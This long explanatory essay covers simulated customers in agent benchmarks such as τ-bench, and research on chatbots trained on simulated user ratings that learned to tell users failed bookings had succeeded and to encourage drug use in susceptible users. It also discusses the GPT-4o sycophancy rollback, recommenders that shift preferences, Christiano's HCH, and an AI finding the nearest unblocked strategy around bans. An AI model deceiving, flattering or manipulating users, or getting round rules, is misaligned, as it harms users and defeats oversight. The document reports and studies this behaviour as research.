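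### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. Another language model plays the agent and has the company's rules and tools for reading and changing a database. The customer can't see what the agent does with those tools.

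In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants to do whichever saves more money and to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle, which saves her $54.04, and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

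When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database exactly matches what a correct agent would have left, and whether the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Running the conversation cost about 61 cents in 2024, and nobody has to read it to score it. But the program misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's rules and still scores 1.

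The simulated customer words things differently each time, so researchers can repeat a task to see how reliable the agent is. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate for two attempts is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%.

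Later benchmarks also simulate the customer. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the customer can use tools too, as people do when technical support asks them to change a setting. *T1-Bench* (2026) tests agents in a wider range of services, with no person involved while the test runs.

### Real people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 simulators play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in both cases.

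For each habit, such as politeness, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gave it a score of 48 on a scale where 100 means equal rates. An overall index combines such scores with two others, for whether the agent succeeded about as often with the simulator as with people and whether the simulator rated the agent as people did. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, at 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

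In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent made mistakes, people sometimes got annoyed and repeated themselves, while simulators tended to apologise and suggest something else.

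The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the four models sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

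Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% seen in people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human data aren't a perfect standard either. The participants were playing a role, with none of their own money at stake. The researchers also had GPT-5 discard conversations in which people seemed to play the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the most awkward customers, the real gap could be larger than the study found.

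### Which people the simulators resemble

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent and 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then picked three tasks the agent had never completed, three it had completed once, and so on, up to three it had completed all five times. The simulated success rate on these tasks therefore averages 50%.

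At each of these six levels, they measured the gap between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with the simulator. The calibration error is the average size of these gaps, in percentage points. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
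|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator predicted the average success rate for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The calibration error was still 11.7 points. For AAVE speakers, the predicted success rate was more than 10 points too high. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The differences between countries were small enough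 to be due to chance.

Among all the American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had completed in three out of five attempts with the simulator. Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so even a perfect simulator would seem to underestimate the agent's success on tasks chosen because they had always failed. This selection effect can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew their tasks from the same 18.

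The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might therefore focus on correcting the agent's database errors and overlook how often people misunderstood it.

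Replacing the simulator can change the score even if the agent stays the same. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of the 115 shop tasks when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing two agents could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

Simulating a particular customer is harder still. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had digital twins of those people repeat the tasks. The twins mostly matched people's decisions about whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but only about 2% chose the same product as their human counterpart. Matching one product in a huge catalogue is a hard test, and the F1 score would be high anyway if nearly everyone bought something.

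### Why a cooperative customer distorts the results

If simulators made every agent look better by the same amount, developers could subtract the difference. But they help some agents more than others. Suppose agent A is good at asking for missing details and agent B is slightly better when it has everything it needs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the customer gives all the details | 80% | 85% |
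| Success when the customer leaves some out | 60% | 35% |
| Overall, if 90% of customers give all the details | 78% | 80% |
| Overall, if 50% do | 70% | 60% |

A developer whose simulated customers nearly always give all the details would choose B, although A would serve real customers much better. These figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that simulators do differ from people in this way. Training could have the same problem, because practising on such customers gives an agent little incentive to learn to ask questions or deal with annoyed customers.

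Simulated customers can also rate the agent too highly. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-5.1 judge the same conversations. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings were on average 1.11 points higher than people's. But the Rufus twins rated their own satisfaction lower than people did, so developers can't assume the error always goes in the same direction.

Real customers aren't always better judges of whether an agent succeeded. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the program is too crude, and it probably is, since other researchers have found faulty tasks in the benchmark. But customers can't see the database, so they may be satisfied when the agent says their refund is on its way, even if it never issued one.

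### Learning to manipulate simulated users

A chatbot trained on customers' ratings can learn to exploit what customers can't see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained it toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated, then had the new version talk to more users.

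In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had worked. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather. In another setting, people talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist and liked being encouraged in bad habits, so it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. The original chatbot had been through safety training and almost never did these things, but it started doing them within a few rounds.

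Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for telling them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users are ordinary and 2% are susceptible. A sensible reply earns 1 point from ordinary users and −1 from susceptible ones, and a harmful reply earns the opposite. The chatbot averages 0.96 points if it gives everyone sensible replies and −0.96 if it gives everyone harmful ones. If it can tell the groups apart, it can average 1 point by giving sensible replies to ordinary users and harmful replies to susceptible ones. The extra 0.04 is small, but it rewards the chatbot for treating 2% of its users badly.

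Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

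Williams and colleagues simulated users because repeated training and deployment with real ones would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. Simulation was clearly useful here because the researchers could let a chatbot encourage someone to relapse without causing a real person to relapse. But they also decided how susceptible users would respond, and described many of them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them.

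### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real people after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also routinely gives promising versions to a small number of users before release and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

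The users in this trial liked the new version, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this persuaded OpenAI to release it, although some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". Many users then complained that ChatGPT flattered them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so we can't tell how much of it came from the ratings.

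Live ratings gave OpenAI evidence that real people liked the new version in the short term, which simulated ratings couldn't provide. But a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone will regret following the chatbot's advice a month later. Average ratings can also rise while a few people are harmed. For example, a comparison of averages will favour an update that pleases 98% of users and encourages the other 2% to stop taking their medication.

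In the simulated study, Williams and colleagues knew which users were susceptible, so they could check what the chatbot said to those users and find a problem that averages would hide. They couldn't find out how common the problem would be outside the simulation.

OpenAI's trial was also an experiment on people, though research rules seldom cover product tests. The trial failed to prevent the problem because the company measured whether people liked the answers, not whether they were good for people. Permission to experiment wouldn't help an AI system that makes the same mistake.

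### Predicting how a recommender would change people

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a system that maximises long-term satisfaction also has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect this before anyone uses the system. A recommender chooses the videos, posts or products that people see. Its logs record what each person saw and picked, but not what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually pick what they like best and sometimes make mistakes, as in the formula for Ana's coffee. They train a neural network to guess a person's current preferences from their history, so that those guesses predict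 the person's next choice well.

The network can then simulate the person. Suppose a company wants to know how a new recommender would affect Ben. It gives the network Ben's history and lets the new recommender choose his next feed. The network predicts what he would pick, and the company adds this predicted choice to his history and repeats the process. After many steps, the network's estimate of Ben's preferences shows how the new recommender would probably change them, although he has never used it.

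The company must still decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring Ben's feed by two other sets of preferences besides his current ones. One is the preferences he started with, much like the frozen ratings in Hibbard's design. The other is the preferences he would have developed if he had seen a random feed, which they use as a rough stand-in for how he would have changed naturally. They then train a recommender to maximise

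E[r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜʳ)].

Here r(u) is how much someone with preferences u would value the items picked from the feed. Ben's preferences are u₀ at the start and uₜ at time t, and uₜʳ is what they would have been at time t if his feeds had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the extra scores count, and E is the average over what might happen.

To test the method, they needed to know people's true preferences, so they invented users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect to see more of. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. They also trained several recommenders directly on the invented users, with these results:

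| Feed scored by | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with extra scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Starting preferences | 2.0 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Preferences after random feeds | 2.0 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Total | 9.7 | 6.3 | 16.1 |

The ordinary long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences people had at the time, but only because it had changed those preferences. Its feed had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. Adding the other two scores largely prevented these changes but made the feed somewhat less engaging.

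A company that may not experiment would have to train and test its recommender inside the learned network. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the network estimated a total of 7.2 for the ordinary long-term recommender, whose true total was 3.4. For the recommender with extra scores, it estimated 15.2, close to the true 15.5. The network ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the ordinary recommender, which was manipulative, was about twice the true total. This may be because that recommender pushed users into states that were rare in the logs, or because it learned to exploit the network's errors, as chatbots do with reward models.

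The network would probably do worse with real people. In the simulation, nothing outside the recommender affected what users wanted, but Ben might start watching medical videos because his father is ill. The network also needs logs from varied recommenders to learn how each kind of feed changes people, so a company that has never shown anyone a random feed would have to guess its effects.

A chatbot company could try something similar with its conversation logs, and estimate how a year of flattery would change what people want from a chatbot. It would need records of people whose chatbots flattered them to different degrees. OpenAI presumably gained some such records when it released the GPT-4o update, but they cover only a few days.

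## Christiano's proposals to compute what a person would say

Simulated participants and customers predict what a person would say next. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more ambitious use for such predictions, which is to define one particular person mathematically and have an AI do what that person would want after thinking about it for a very long time.

### A goal defined by a hypothetical person

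An AI's designers could describe a process for working out what is good for people and tell the AI to aim for the result, instead of writing down what is good themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. According to the reference entry *Indirect normativity*, the result might be, for example, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano turned the idea into an exact definition. As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

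Suppose the person is Ana. Researchers record what she sees and hears for a while, along with everything she says and does. In a simplified form, the proposal then defines Ana as

p = the shortest program for which p(x₁, …, xₜ) = yₜ at every recorded moment t.

xₜ is what Ana perceives at moment t, and yₜ is how she responds. (A version that allows for chance would weigh a program's length against its fit, as Hibbard's observing agent does. A detailed model of Ana's brain could also replace p.) The definition puts p in a hypothetical setting with a powerful computer and centuries to think. p's final output determines U, which the AI tries to maximise. Christiano proposes a similar goal in *Indirect decision theory*, where the value of a world is how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

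The AI can pursue this goal without running p. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. We can still estimate it from a theorem, by which roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, we can be fairly sure that Ana wouldn't decide in favour of torturing people, however long she thought. Christiano expected an AI as smart as we are to reach such conclusions too, perhaps by watching real people or asking them. It could start on ordinary hardware and improve its estimate of U as it became more capable.

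In practice, the AI might still want to compute U more precisely, and critics worried that it could take over enormous resources to do so. If it ran a detailed model of Ana for centuries, the model might also deserve protection.

### From a record to a person

The definition is useful only if the shortest program behaves like Ana. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano had already described reasons it might not. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws from a simple starting point, a short program could compute the whole universe and then read off what happens where Ana is. Around 350 bits could pick out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe at one second. A program that listed the connections in Ana's brain would be much longer, since a human brain has at least 100 trillion of them.

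The universe program would reproduce the record perfectly, but it wouldn't separate Ana from everything around her, so we couldn't use it to predict how she would respond to the hypothetical setting. Christiano also considered what would happen if someone with far more computing power were simulating our world. They could control what went into the record without anyone here noticing, and so influence what the AI aims for.

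A short record could leave out nearly everything about Ana. A 6,500-word interview, about the length of those by Park and colleagues, takes roughly 300,000 bits to store as plain text. As in Hibbard's proof, one program replays the record, so the shortest program that reproduces it can't be much longer than the record itself. Storing one bit for each of 100 trillion connections in her brain would take 100 trillion bits, and Ana would have to talk nonstop for more than 70,000 years to produce that much text. This comparison is rough, because much of her brain's wiring may be the same in everyone or irrelevant to her decisions.

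*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain the difference between a simulation and an emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate their style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would reproduce the processes in the person's brain, so it would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

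Christiano thinks the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify. A model of Ana that is slightly wrong soon makes bad predictions, so observations quickly rule it out. This is a good argument about ordinary situations, but nobody has spent centuries alone with an immensely powerful computer. Two programs could make the same predictions about every conversation Ana has had but different predictions about whether 200 years of solitude would make her wise or drive her mad. Recording more of her ordinary life might never show which program was right.

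Someone also has to design the setting, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that this involves hidden moral choices. Hungry people are less charitable, for example, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others. The designers would also have to decide how long the deliberation lasts and, most controversially, whose brain to use.

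### Whether the AI could influence its own goal

An AI that maximises U would do best if U were easy to maximise, so early readers of Christiano's proposal worried that the AI might influence what Ana decides. It can't send her a message, because she exists only in a definition. But she might use her powerful computer to predict how the AI would behave under each goal she is considering. If she foresaw that it would do a bad job with demanding goals, she might choose an easier one. The AI could then benefit from being the kind of system that pursues demanding goals badly.

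The usual reply is that the deliberation should take no input from the AI, and that Ana should write down her answer without simulating the AI or predicting its reaction. Her decision then can't depend on how the AI behaves. This reverses the familiar safety idea of sealing an AI in a box and trying not to let it talk its way out, since here the person is in the box and has to keep the AI out.

I think this reply works if Ana follows the rule, but she would have a good reason to break it. Before settling on a goal that will shape the world, she would probably want to check what the AI would do with it. Some readers thought she might reasonably check once she understood enough to do it safely, but nobody knows how much she would need to understand.

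Other AIs could interfere too. A participant in the discussion *An argument against indirect normativity* agrees that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take control of an AI that wasn't designed to resist it. But he points out that this can also happen to AIs whose goals people specify directly.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano later described a way to replace centuries of solitary thought with many short sessions. He calls it HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine gives the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine too. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

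Suppose someone gives Hugh the volunteers' records from the earlier example and asks whether check-in messages help. In the raw totals, people who got messages improved less often than people who didn't.

1. Hugh asks the machine what else could explain the difference. A copy looks at who received messages and answers that most of them were lonely.
2. Hugh asks for the figures for lonely people only. A second copy answers that those who got messages improved more often, by 10 points.
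3. Hugh asks for the figures for everybody else. A third copy finds the same 10-point gain.
4. Hugh asks what would happen if everyone got messages, or nobody did. A fourth copy averages the two groups and answers that the improvement rate would be 10 points higher with messages for everyone.

Hugh concludes that the messages help. Each copy had only a small task, and any of them could have split it further.

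The copies add thinking time but no data. If the volunteers hadn't recorded who was lonely, a billion copies of Hugh couldn't work out the effect of the messages. Christiano accepts this limit in *Implementing our considered judgment*, which describes the idea in more detail. He writes that when a machine asks what it should do and nobody knows a crucial fact, the right answer may be to run an experiment. If a rule forbids experiments, the copies can only recommend asking people or choosing cautiously.

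Splitting a question can work extremely well when no facts are missing. To find out whether White can force a win in chess, Hugh lists White's moves and asks the machine whether White wins after each one. The copies do the same for the moves that follow, until a copy sees a checkmate and reports it. Even as a mediocre player, Hugh could get the right answer, as long as he handled draws and repeated positions properly.

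Christiano states the general requirement as an equation:

J(Q) = R^J(Q) for every question Q.

J(Q) is the machine's answer, and R^J(Q) is the answer Hugh would give after a few days of work with the machine's help. When the two are equal, further thought wouldn't change Hugh's mind. A theorem guarantees that at least one J meets this condition, if answers may involve chance. But there can be several, and some could be awful. For example, if every answer were a text so manipulative that anyone who read it repeated it, Hugh would repeat it too, and the two answers would still be equal.

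Ordinary mistakes could also add up. If there are six layers of copies, starting with a single copy, and each copy asks three others except in the last layer, where they answer unaided, there are 364 copies in all. If each has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 3% of the time. If the copies instead ask every question in three different ways and use the majority answer, the final answer is right almost 99% of the time. But this assumes that the mistakes are independent, and the copies all share Hugh's blind spots.

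Christiano hopes that careful checking would remove errors faster than it introduced them, but he admits that it wouldn't work for everyone. A four-year-old with the machine would still give poor answers about economics, because a child doesn't know to ask how to approach a question. Christiano thinks adults probably know enough, but he hasn't proved it.

### Training a machine to approximate HCH

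HCH relies less on extreme situations than the 2012 proposal did. No copy lives through centuries, and a real Hugh can spend a few days on a question, so developers can compare his answers with the machine's. In Christiano's version, a prediction program answers 99% of questions by itself. The other 1% of the time, it also triggers a training round. A person then answers a practice question with the program's help, and the program learns from the answer. Hugh can agree to all this, so even a ban on tests without consent would allow it.

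Christiano first considered drawing practice questions at random from all possible computer files, but nearly all of those are gibberish, so a program could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still get every real question wrong. And if random noise happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, Hugh might suspect a trick and answer strangely. In the improved version, the program also learns to predict which questions come up in real use and practises on those. This reduces distribution shift, the difference between practice and real questions, though the program could still fail on a rare and important question.

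Such a system can't be more capable than the program that makes the predictions. Christiano wrote in 2016 that he didn't know whether the system would be equally capable, though he suspected it wouldn't. He also thought that the more guarded Hugh is about the answers he reads, the more likely the system is to serve his interests, but the less it can do.

### Christiano's later doubts

Christiano has since explained that his main worry about the 2012 definition was that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract goal. A smaller worry was that the people in the definition live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

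In a later version, the AI therefore computes what people living in the real world under an AI's protection would say. Today's Ana leaves the decision to a future Ana, who can leave it to a later one, and so on. Each says what she wants for her own future, ideally without being able to tell whether her world is real or only a possibility the AI is considering.

This creates a new problem. Suppose a future Ana realises that the AI made a serious mistake years earlier. If she reports it, the AI will steer towards a different future, in which she might not exist, so she has a reason to say that everything is fine. Christiano acknowledged that he didn't know how to deal with this.

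### How close researchers are to emulating a brain

A model of Ana's brain could show how she thinks, so nobody would have to infer it from what she says. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions the hope that emulations could one day provide a "ground-truth" for human values. To build one, researchers need to map the connections between neurons, record what the neurons do, and combine both in a working model. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far they had got by autumn 2025:

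| | Neurons | Connections mapped | What models can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | Zigzag crawling and simple reactions |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Activity behind feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Part of one cubic millimetre | Activity in parts of the visual system |
| Human | 86 billion | A small part of one cubic millimetre | Rough patterns of activity across the brain |

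The fly model, by Shiu and colleagues (2024), is the most relevant success. It contains more than 127,000 neurons, connected as in a real fly. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a single connection, which they set using existing knowledge of how flies respond to sugar. The model then matched 91% of 164 experimental results. But its neurons don't fire unless stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how neurons behave. It can help explain why a fly extends its mouthparts, but it doesn't emulate everything the fly does.

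The number of neurons is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of more than 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating a century of deliberation at that speed would take at least 6,500 years. More importantly, its wiring came from brain scans too coarse to show individual connections, so it doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

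The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the original release included only 104 that people had fully checked. Checking took experts more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take around 150 million years of full-time work.

Better software is bringing this down, but the cost is still very high even for a mouse. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion to check the results. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

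Mapping the connections also requires a dead brain, which researchers preserve and cut into extremely thin slices. While Ana was alive, they could record only a tiny sample of her neurons. In one study, a single probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once during brain surgery, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

Even a complete map and much better recordings might not be enough. Different models can often fit the same recordings, so researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. One team did this in roundworms, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that the signals often travelled differently than the map of connections suggested. The technique uses genetic changes that make neurons respond to light, and it isn't currently an option in living people. Unless researchers learn from animals how to predict what a neuron does from its structure,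 an emulation meant to spare Ana from experiments might first require experiments on her brain.

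## Arguments against modelling people in detail

If researchers could emulate Ana, they could have a chatbot ignore the emulation for a day to see how Ana would react, without anyone ignoring Ana herself. But a computation that reproduces Ana's thinking might also feel lonely. If it does, the researchers have run the forbidden experiment on someone who can't refuse or complain. Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for harm to morally significant minds inside a computation.

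Some critics also fear that an AI with a detailed model of people will be better able to deceive them, and will do more harm if it malfunctions. Both arguments count against several of the substitutes for experiments, because those substitutes work better the more accurately they predict people.

### When a model of a person might be a person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, raised the problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He compared predicting people to predicting planets. Early astronomers used circles moving on circles, which looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers predicted the planets' motion much better by calculating, moment by moment, how simplified planets move under gravity, and they deduced that Neptune existed from oddities in the orbit of Uranus.

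An AI trying to predict Ana as accurately as possible may end up calculating a simplified version of her thoughts from one moment to the next. This could be a problem even if the result isn't Ana, because it could be a different person who believes she is Ana. If asked whether she was conscious, she would say yes, for much the same reasons as Ana would.

An AI would probably run many such models to compare different theories about each person. With a million models of each of 1,000 lonely users, it would run a billion. Some models might be unhappier than any real user, and the AI would delete each one when its predictions failed. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article in an online encyclopedia about making AI safe, calls these deletions murder if the models are people. Nobody would notice from outside, because the AI could treat every real user kindly while people suffered inside it. Hibbard's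 observing agent would be an extreme case, because some of the many programs it has to try would presumably contain people.

Many of these worries apply only if computations can be conscious, and experts disagree about whether they can. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected or leaned against it.

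One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that novelists also simulate people, and are usually advised to be cruel to their characters. The reader thought this was probably fine, because the characters in our heads aren't detailed enough to be people. Another reader asked why it would be wrong to delete a model painlessly if it would never have existed otherwise. A third replied that, by this reasoning, it would be acceptable for our parents to kill us painlessly.

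### A test that must never clear a person

Yudkowsky proposed screening models with a nonperson predicate before the AI runs them. This test must return 1 for every program that is a person, but it may also return 1 for any number of programs that aren't. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that a program is not a person, and the AI may run only the programs that get a 0.

Such a test is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful. It could flag every program. Presumably it could also clear only programs that stop within a thousand steps, since that seems far too few for anybody's thoughts. This second test would clear the formula that predicts how often Ana drinks coffee, but no model that could predict how she would cope with grief. A limit on a program's length wouldn't work, because Christiano's short program for the whole universe would include everyone in it.

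A useful test has to approve models that predict people well, and nobody knows which of those models are safe. Yudkowsky thought that in principle we would only need to understand consciousness well enough to recognise when it is absent. But he suspected that we couldn't resolve half of our confusion about consciousness without resolving the rest, and he admitted that he had no useful test.

Approving whole categories of programs is risky too. Arbital gives the example of seemingly harmless programs that simulate gravity. An enormous system of moving bodies could in theory act as a computer, and that computer could run a simulated person.

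We also can't rely on asking a program whether it feels anything, because its answer may reflect its training more than any feelings it has. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) explains that developers train language models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions. When the researchers overrode this safety training, the models' judgements about which things have minds moved closer to people's.

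Lists of the signs of consciousness are of limited help in showing that a program isn't conscious. Bradley and Saad discuss one that Butlin and colleagues (2023) derived from leading scientific theories. A program with many of the signs might be conscious, which is a reason to be careful with it. But a nonperson predicate would have to establish that a program without the signs can't be conscious, and the theories are too uncertain to support that conclusion.

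Yudkowsky argued that if we left the question to a cleverer AI, that AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Even a nearly perfect test might not be good enough. If all the billion models were people and the test wrongly cleared one in a million, the AI would still run 1,000 people.

### Getting round a ban

Developers could forbid the kinds of model that seem most likely to be people, rather than test each model. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why a capable AI might get around such a rule without intending harm.

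Its main example is an AI that tries to make people happy. At first, it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it works out that heroin would make people happier, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin. The AI then turns to cocaine. When the programmers penalise every drug on the official list, the AI starts to design a new one. After they penalise giving people drugs against their will, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade them to take heroin.

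Forbidding a behaviour doesn't change the AI's goal, so each time the AI looks for the best plan that the rules still allow. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the AI was attempting the forbidden behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored highly by the AI's own measure. A very similar behaviour will often score nearly as highly. The chatbot that switched from lying about bookings to discouraging them did something like this.

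This doesn't happen in every situation. In noughts and crosses, programmers could forbid the centre square, then check the other eight and confirm that none of them works the same way as the centre, but the real world has too many possibilities to check.

A ban on detailed models of people could fail in the same way. If the rule forbids simulating a brain cell by cell, the AI might calculate someone's thoughts in a coarser way that is still conscious. If the rule forbids emulating any particular person, the AI might emulate a blend of Ana and Ben. It would only be looking for the most accurate predictions the rule allows. But if the features that make a model accurate also make it a person, the search will tend to find models that are people and that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

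Arbital therefore recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. For models of people, this means approving only kinds of model known to be safe, which again requires a nonperson predicate.

Commenting on the article, Christiano thought that any design of the form "maximise this, but without doing that" was hopeless anyway, and that reasonable developers wouldn't rely on one. If we can't define exactly what we want, he argued, we should build a system that doesn't maximise an exactly defined goal. This is good advice about happiness, but it is harder to follow for prediction, because developers usually train a predictive model to maximise an exactly defined goal, its accuracy.

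### Predicting people without simulating them

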